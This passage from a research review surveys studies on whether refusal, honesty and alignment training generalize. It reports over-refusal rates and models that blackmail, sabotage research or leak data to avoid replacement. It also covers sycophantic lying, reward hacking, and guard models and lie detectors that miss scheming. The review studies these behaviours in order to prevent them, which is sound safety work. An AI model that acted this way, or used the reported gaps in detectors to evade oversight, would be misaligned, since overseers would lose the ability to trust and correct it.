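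They then compared fixed refusals with responses that explained why each request was harmful. After safety training, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions and measured how often the models gave harmful responses on AdvBench. The last column shows the net share of non-harmful responses lost during this fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety responses | Harmful before | Harmful after | Share lost |
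|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoned | 29% | 59% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed | 24% | 87% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasoned | 11% | 70% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | 42% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoned | 35% | 61% | 39% |

The effect of training on reasoned responses lasted longer in all three models, but by the end of the harmless training even the models trained this way responded harmfully to most of the requests. Part of their advantage came from being safer before the harmless training began. Zhang and colleagues did not find the benefit for over-refusal that Kim and Kim did, since reasoned and fixed responses led to similar rates on XSTest.

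What happens inside a model during harmless training is less clear. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked the refusal directions of a Llama model while they trained it on a few harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the directions shifted. Penalizing changes along the refusal directions during training kept models about as safe as before. However, the detailed measurements come from training on harmful data, so they do not show that harmless data reduce safety in the same way.

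Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on harmless data that reverses a model's refusals can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Developers who add near-misses to reduce over-refusal therefore need to keep testing both whether the model answers harmless requests and whether it refuses harmful ones.

### Which kinds of variety help

Training on political prompts alone nearly eliminated unsafe responses on general benchmarks, so refusal hardly needs varied topics to spread. Varied topics may do more to help a model tell harmful prompts from safe ones. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with published ones for ThinkSafe, a similar method that starts from the same model and uses harmful prompts on general topics. ThinkSafe reduced unsafe responses on the three benchmarks to an average of 5.6%, with false refusals on only 1.2% of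 safe XSTest prompts. In the bell-curve calculation, that is a gap of 3.8, compared with 2.7 before training and 2.3 after training on politics alone. At least one version of ThinkSafe also trains on harmless prompts, so topic variety may not explain the whole difference.

Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones has the best evidence for improving a model's judgement about what to refuse, and a few hundred well-matched examples can help more than thousands of general ones. The examples need to cover varied topics, because those about politics did not help with other topics. Specific reasons are easy to add to the training responses because they need no new prompts, but the evidence that they reduce over-refusal is mixed, and they slow the loss of refusal in later training without preventing it.

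Models often do not refuse harmful requests in languages or formats where their refusal direction would still work if something activated it. The obvious remedy is to add examples in those languages and formats to refusal training, but none of these studies tested it. If the added examples work by making the model more likely to refuse in general, they will also cause over-refusal, so each new language or format probably needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as harmful requests.

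## Honesty: general and topic-specific representations of truth

Honesty is harder to test than refusal. A refusal is visible in the text, but a false answer may be a lie or a mistake, and telling them apart requires evidence of what the model represents as true. Honesty training could carry over between topics if models had one shared feature for truth, but researchers have disagreed about whether they do.

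### Truth directions and the word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early methods of reading truth from a model's activations and found that they failed in very basic ways, for example on statements containing "not". A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly is probably detecting something other than truth.

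In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's Llama 2 models represent simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Within each set, true and false statements separated clearly along a line. The lines for different sets often pointed the same way, but those for statements and their negations could be roughly perpendicular. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

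Marks and Tegmark suggest that models also represent how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Here are invented activations for a network that encodes both truth and association.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
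| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 |

Suppose a probe's direction is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones. Training on the two plain statements gives the direction (2, 4). The true negated statement then scores 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one scores 6, so the probe misclassifies both. Training on all four statements gives (2, 0), which classifies everything correctly. If association were only as strong as truth, the plain statements would give (2, 2) and the negated statements (2, −2). These directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained on one pair could not distinguish true from false in the other.

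Real models show much the same pattern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain facts misclassified almost all negated facts in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on both plain and negated statements about cities, it classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the larger one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this by using a classifier given only the text, which scored 50%, the same as guessing.

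The number probes look worse on the same check. A probe trained on "larger than" statements got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The text-only classifier got none right, presumably because it had learned that a big number in first place means "true". The smaller model's probe behaved almost the same way.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate within a plane in several models from Google and Meta. Negated statements separate along a different direction from plain ones, which explains the earlier failures. They also report that their classifier detected more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

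Pretraining could produce a truth feature without anyone labelling statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

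Differences between tasks, like negation, are an obstacle to a general truth direction. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one task fail to generalize to others, and argued that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides can be right, because a model can have general and topic-specific truth directions at the same time. They tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether an action was wrong).

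They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and expert, in which the model kept its original answer.

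The other set defined lies by what the user expects. A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies.

They scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest statements score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still flag many honest statements if its threshold is badly chosen.

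| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Lies defined by expectation | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as good as the best single-domain probe |

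The failure on expectation-defined lies partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as a lie. The labels in this set contradict the facts, so a perfect detector of factual truth would score 0. The actual score of about 0.55 suggests that the prompt disrupts whatever the probes were detecting. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying because the model's answer contradicts one it has already given. The result was nearly the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

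### What a broadly trained probe finds

Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between narrow probes does not rule out a general truth direction, because probes trained on narrow data may fail to find it. This happened with negation in the toy network, where truth had its own direction all along. Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe on new examples, but only from domains that were already in its training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a stricter test. According to Ying and colleagues, it found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks.

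A direction that works in every domain may not be a shared feature. The combined probe could be adding up several topic-specific features, like the single rule that worked for both topics in toy network B. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their results. Transfer from definitional to empirical truth is better evidence of sharing, because a probe trained only on definitional truth could not have learned a separate feature for empirical truth.

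To look for directions of different breadth, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a test about insider trading, and the next few were also accurate across domains. After removing these and some directions shared by only a few domains, the researchers still found directions that worked well in one domain but barely beat chance elsewhere. In a separate test, they erased the information that identified one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds then transferred to some domains and failed on others, so the sharing is often partial.

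### A better measure of similarity

Several studies had taken low cosine similarity between truth directions as evidence that the model represents truth separately for each task. Ying and colleagues show that this can be misleading. Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, compares two probe directions *a* and *b* using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary and vary together:

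*a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*)·√(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)).

This weighted cosine similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. Differences between the probes barely affect it if they lie along directions in which the activations hardly vary. For example, suppose the probes' directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look almost opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first activation.

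The weighted measure accounted for nearly all the variation in how well probes transferred between domains (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Some of this success follows from how the measure is defined, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, and any other probe whose scores correlate closely with it must also do well. The measure also requires data from the new domain, so developers can't use it to predict transfer to situations that nobody has sampled. It is mainly useful for showing that probes with nearly perpendicular directions can detect much the same information. The study of 66 values in Anthropic's constitution used ordinary cosine similarity, which may partly explain why its similarity scores predicted transfer between values only loosely.

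### Reading truth and acting on it

To test whether a model uses truth directions when it answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Topic-specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These effects are too small to change many answers, but they count against the hope that strengthening a general truth feature would make a model more truthful.

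One explanation is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with these questions. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the scores even more. Another explanation is that the combined probe found a sum of topic-specific features, and that only the separate features affect the model's output.

Marks and Tegmark had more success with a different task, in which models labeled statements as true or false. By changing a model's activations, they made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Perhaps models use a general truth feature when they judge statements and more specific ones when they recall facts. If so, it would matter to developers whether honesty training strengthens the feature that a probe can read or the ones that produce the answer.

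### How post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also further apart in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly.

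The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts that learning more tasks makes representations more similar. Here, a broad round of post-training seems to have made two related representations less similar. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though they did not test whether reversing this change would reduce sycophancy. The comparison also can't show which part of post-training caused the change, or whether the breadth of the training mattered.

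### Lie detectors trained on more kinds of lie

If a general feature for lying exists, training on more kinds of lie should help a detector find it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings, including flattery, denial of abilities and false accounts of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" and held out half the kinds of lie for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the held-out kinds, and combining more datasets did not help.

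Detectors transferred to cases that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to make pictures from text characters also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The labels may partly explain these results, since about a quarter of them changed when the researchers had a stronger model check them. Qwen3 235B, a larger model, scored 0.98–0.99 without being trained as a detector, when it was simply asked about the lies.

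Activation probes also transfer poorly. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports that, across five models, probes averaged AUROCs of 0.88–0.91 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.468 when tested on a different one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes and found that many failed when a model played a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. In Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026), detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt caused the lying, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie.

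Even a perfect truth detector would miss some dishonesty, because some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. The breadth that helps a probe recognize false statements may therefore do little for honesty in the wider sense of not misleading people.

### Honesty training on censored models

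Training the model itself is a more direct test of whether honesty generalizes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used two Qwen3 models that their developer had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers about these subjects but occasionally correct ones, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 90 of these as the test and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include.

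They then fine-tuned the models on honesty data unrelated to the censored subjects. The most effective dataset came from Dietz, Wale and colleagues' *Split Personality Training* (2026). In it, a user asks whether the previous response was fully honest and unbiased, and the model answers truthfully. Only some of the previous responses were deceptive, so the model also had to learn when there was nothing to confess. After training, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts over ten responses to each question, up from 26% before.

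Training on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers with no special emphasis on honesty, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the best honesty data. The large improvement may therefore not come entirely from honesty transferring to new subjects. The benefit of Alpaca disappeared when the researchers replaced its answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. This is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning of any kind weakens the censorship, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have shifted the models towards non-Chinese values.

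Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, found more support for a general effect of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own arguments about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. On the same censorship questions, government framing fell by about 14 percentage points whether the training conclusions were true or false. They also trained on a stricter set of 34 false conclusions, chosen to be persuasive. A probe could recover the correct answer from the model's activations for 74% of these conclusions. This training made answers about censored subjects somewhat more dishonest but had no effect on a separate test of lying under pressure.

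Casademunt and colleagues also tried mixing two dialogue formats while keeping the total number of examples the same. The dataset they selected as best used only one format, but this is weak evidence against variety because they chose it using just ten questions. They did not vary the number of topics separately.

### Narrow honesty data with different kinds of mistake

Honesty training on a narrow task can make models more honest in very different situations. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more likely to admit to hidden objectives when questioned. Those objectives came from prompts, so the result may not apply to objectives acquired in training.

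Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, studied which part of this method matters. Each training dialogue begins with an answer to a factual question. Half of these answers are wrong, and the model learns to say truthfully whether the answer was wrong. They trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on the same questions, one with wrong answers the model never gave by itself and the other with the model's own mistakes.

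Training on foreign mistakes transferred much better than training on the model's own mistakes. In one test, the models were prompted to defend an answer and conceal any error. The model trained on foreign mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without training. The gap between the two models was also large when they acted as tutors with a secret aim, such as obtaining the user's email address.

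The better transfer came with a serious side effect: the model trained on foreign mistakes learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On factual questions that the original model could answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, against 11% for the other version and 9% for the original model. Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference in transfer. They suspected that the model might believe its own mistakes, but varying how often the model itself gave the mistakes it was trained on had little effect. Both versions used the same questions and format, so neither topic breadth nor format breadth explains the difference. All the results come from one model, and mostly from single runs.

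Dietz and colleagues avoid the side effect by putting the honesty training in a separate set of weights, which they switch on only to question the model about its earlier answers. The training therefore can't make the model's ordinary answers less accurate or more honest.

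## Whether broader alignment training generalizes further

Developers want many of an assistant's values to carry over at once, not just a single value such as honesty or refusal, including into situations nobody has thought of. During 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tried several ways to achieve this with alignment training, the part of post-training that aims to instil values. In almost every test, something else changed along with the breadth of the data, such as response quality or what the reward measured.

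### Advice instead of test-like dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

| Added training data | Approximate rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas with good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
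| Test-like dilemmas with good actions and ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without a final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

In every example in the first set, an assistant did the right thing in a situation much like the test, but training on this set reduced misbehaviour by only about a third. For the second set, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the responses, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it spent more of each response explaining its ethical reasons. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. However, the most effective version of the instruction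 also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the responses may also have expressed somewhat different values.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only recommends what to do. These conversations look much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit.

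Breadth is one possible reason. The researchers wrote the advice prompts from different sections of Claude's constitution, so the prompts probably covered more principles than the test-like dilemmas, which all had a similar structure. But varied prompts were not enough. In the full procedure, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19% (last row of the table). Skipping a similar step that improved the prompts made little difference (2%, within the margin of error).

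The advice data also complicate the explanation that the blackmail came mainly from a lack of tool use in safety training. Like the earlier safety data, they contained no tool use, yet training on them nearly eliminated misbehaviour in scenarios with tools. The earlier data therefore probably lacked something else as well. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI was not named Claude. The researchers suggest that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, and many of those characters come from science fiction.

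### Tools that the model never needs

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing breadth of format alone. Kutasov and colleagues started with safety exercises for reinforcement learning that covered many topics but mostly consisted of a harmful request in a plain chat. They made new versions with the same user messages, but added descriptions of software tools that were not useful for the task and more varied system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts).

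Models trained on a mixture of plain and altered exercises improved faster in the three scenarios than models trained only on plain ones. The difference was small but significant. This fits the three-feature refusal example, in which a harmful request from outside chat added weight to the harm feature but not to the chat feature.

The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which of them helped. Some of the new system prompts also described a situation that supposedly justified fulfilling the harmful request. This made the exercises harder as well as more varied, and harder exercises might have helped even in a single format.

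### Twelve domains or one

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) varied the subject matter in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user is about to publish a health article and asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier really exists. A good response withdraws the claim, does not invent a replacement, and offers only claims the user can check.

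These conversations made up 5% of the data in a round of reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. The researchers compared the two models on 53 evaluations that they had not used to design the training. These covered deception, safety, health and reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a trick, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of the evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

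In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On a test of reward hacking in impossible programming tasks, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

The health-only result is strong evidence that alignment data do not need to cover many subjects to generalize. If they did, the health-only model should have stayed close to the baseline outside health. But only the subject of its alignment data was narrow. Health conversations can still train several traits, such as honesty about evidence, caution about stopping a drug suddenly, and respect for the patient's own choices. The rest of the training mix was also broad, as was the model's earlier training.

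The result doesn't show that breadth is useless either. The health-only model gained an average of 11.3 points on 19 evaluations that exclude health, while the model trained on all 12 domains gained an average of 9.1 on 53 evaluations that include it. These averages aren't directly comparable, because some evaluations leave more room for improvement than others. Breadth would have helped if the 12-domain model gained more than 11.3 points on the same 19 evaluations, and hurt if it gained less. A fair comparison would test both models on the same evaluations, ideally alongside models trained on equal amounts of data from three or six domains.

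Training aimed at a single fault can also carry over to new tests of that fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduced one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Across ten faults, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent tried to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have kept it from finding methods that fit only one. This is a more modest transfer than from health to programming, because the fault stays the same.

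### The same conversations with a different reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same 5% of trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

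The two models saw equally varied prompts, so prompt variety cannot explain the difference between them. Any benefit of breadth in this kind of training seems to depend on a reward that identifies the intended behaviour. A small benefit from varied prompts alone could still have gone undetected.

Research on refusal shows that varied prompts can be harmful when the responses are uniform. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) attributes false refusals to safety data that pair diverse harmful prompts with nearly identical refusals, rather than to a lack of data. Kim and Kim also found that more data did not remove the problem. Training on reasons alone kept its advantage over training on stock refusals when the safety dataset grew from 256 examples to as many as 2,048.

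The trait reward made OpenAI's model refuse more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. The model still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered, so refusals don't account for most of the improvement. Few everyday requests resemble harmful ones, so the small increase there doesn't rule out a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests that seem dangerous.

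### Pressure and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the models under pressure by instructing them, before each conversation, to play a character who gives bad medical advice. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful medical helper improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait training had not just made the model ignore instructions. But all five evaluations were in areas close to the training data, so they do not show whether the resistance extends to other subjects.

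In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how much each model's score fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
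| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad health advice almost as readily as the other model, but the damage spread much less. That would be valuable to a developer whose model other people will fine-tune. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the comparison. The other model had not been through this round of reinforcement learning, so a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might give the same protection. Fine-tuning the baseline trained on the standard mix would test this. The tests of pressure and fine-tuning also used only models trained on several domains, so they don't show whether a broader set of domains makes values last longer.

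### Explaining principles before giving examples

Another approach is to teach a model the principles behind its training examples. Li and colleagues did this with model spec midtraining, a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. During midtraining, the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss the spec. It then learns from example conversations during fine-tuning.

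In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

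The fine-tuning data fitted both explanations, so more examples of the same kind would not have determined which one the model learned. Adding tasks that all test the same distinction has a similar problem. A developer could add examples where the explanations disagree, such as a choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one, but the documents determined which explanation the model learned without any such examples. For a real constitution, it would be hard to think of every pair of explanations that the examples fail to separate, which is a good argument for stating the intended explanation.

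Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more realistic problem. The model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, so the test differed from them in format as well as subject. With both midtraining and fine-tuning, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on responses that included written reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

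Midtraining also added 41 million tokens of training, so the researchers tested whether more fine-tuning could have the same effect by increasing the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach similar results, not counting the midtraining documents. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour without midtraining. The test could not measure any further improvement, so it cannot show whether midtraining would still help at that scale on harder problems.

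### More rules or more reasons

Li and colleagues also compared breadth with explanation more directly. They wrote three specs around the same five rules and trained a model on each. The first spec gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. The second and third specs were the same length, and all three models received the same amount of training.

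Explanations and extra rules both reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Adding specific rules is a form of breadth, because it covers more situations. This experiment suggests that such coverage helps, but that giving reasons does more to stop a model from finding a way around the rules. It used only five rules and one family of scenarios, so the relative benefits could be different for a full constitution.

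Kutasov and colleagues obtained similar benefits from documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about AI characters who behave well. This training reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. Because the stories varied in subject and also explained the characters' reasons, the result does not show how much each feature contributed. The researchers are unsure whether their emphasis on healthy ways of handling emotions mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

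A model can learn what a document says without adopting it. After training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods. Still, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, so they had probably learned more than how to recite it.

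### Whether the effects last

The evidence on how well midtraining survives later training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that its benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes other work in which the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training. In that work, midtraining also didn't clearly improve results on more realistic chat and tool-use tests.

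The difference may come from what the later training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues used exercises that targeted harmlessness, which would probably maintain the values introduced in midtraining. Training a model to solve reasoning problems doesn't specifically reinforce those values. If so, the reassuring result applies mainly to developers who continue alignment training to the end.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also describes a study of constitutional midtraining, which trains a model on documents that discuss a constitution. This training improved behaviour in several settings, but its effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or handle conflicts after supervised fine-tuning. Another study found that results depended on details of the training setup and on cues in the context. These findings suggest that explanations can change how a model generalizes from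 its examples, but do not reliably make its values robust.

### A monitor trained on more kinds of failure

The most careful test of variety concerns guard models, which are classifiers that read an assistant's conversations and flag unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on ordinary safety data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme sycophancy and lying about the use of tools. One guard model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of 39% across the seven excluded kinds. It caught fewer than 1% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool.

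Feng and colleagues then added some of the seven kinds of failure to the training data and tested the models on the others. Better results alone would not prove that variety helps, because two of the kinds might be similar. For instance, training on one kind of lie about tools helped with the other. The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same added data. In the first, they trained separate guard models, each with one added kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. In the second, they trained one guard model on all six other kinds together.

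Suppose the test contains 100 sycophantic conversations, and the six separate models together catch 50. If the model trained on all six kinds also catches 50, similarity between particular kinds is enough to explain the result. If it catches 70, it has learned something from the combination that the separate models didn't learn from any single addition.

The combined model did much better than the separate ones on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most other kinds of unsafe behavior. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone. But their comparison may slightly underestimate the benefit of diversity. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations. Together, the six separate models could wrongly flag up to 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and this looser limit helps them catch more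 unsafe conversations. On the other hand, the combined model learned from more examples than any separate model did, so part of its advantage may come from the quantity of data.

This evidence applies only indirectly to an assistant's own values, because a guard model judges someone else's behaviour, and a model can fail to recognize dishonesty without being dishonest itself. But an assistant also has to recognize when a value applies, and training a guard model on six kinds of failure can leave it almost as bad at recognizing a seventh as it was before.

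### Values in everyday use

Experiments usually compare models in a few scenarios, but Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined ordinary use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice, split equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers then looked for groups of values that tended to appear together, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

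They found four main axes, and the one running from warmth to rigour varied the most between languages. Claude's responses leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise for the user's ideas, and furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, with more corrections and challenges to assumptions. A user who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan might therefore think better of the plan than one who asks in Russian.

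The balance between deference and caution was more stable across languages. Together, the four axes accounted for only 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic tested for language bias in the labels but could not fully rule it out.

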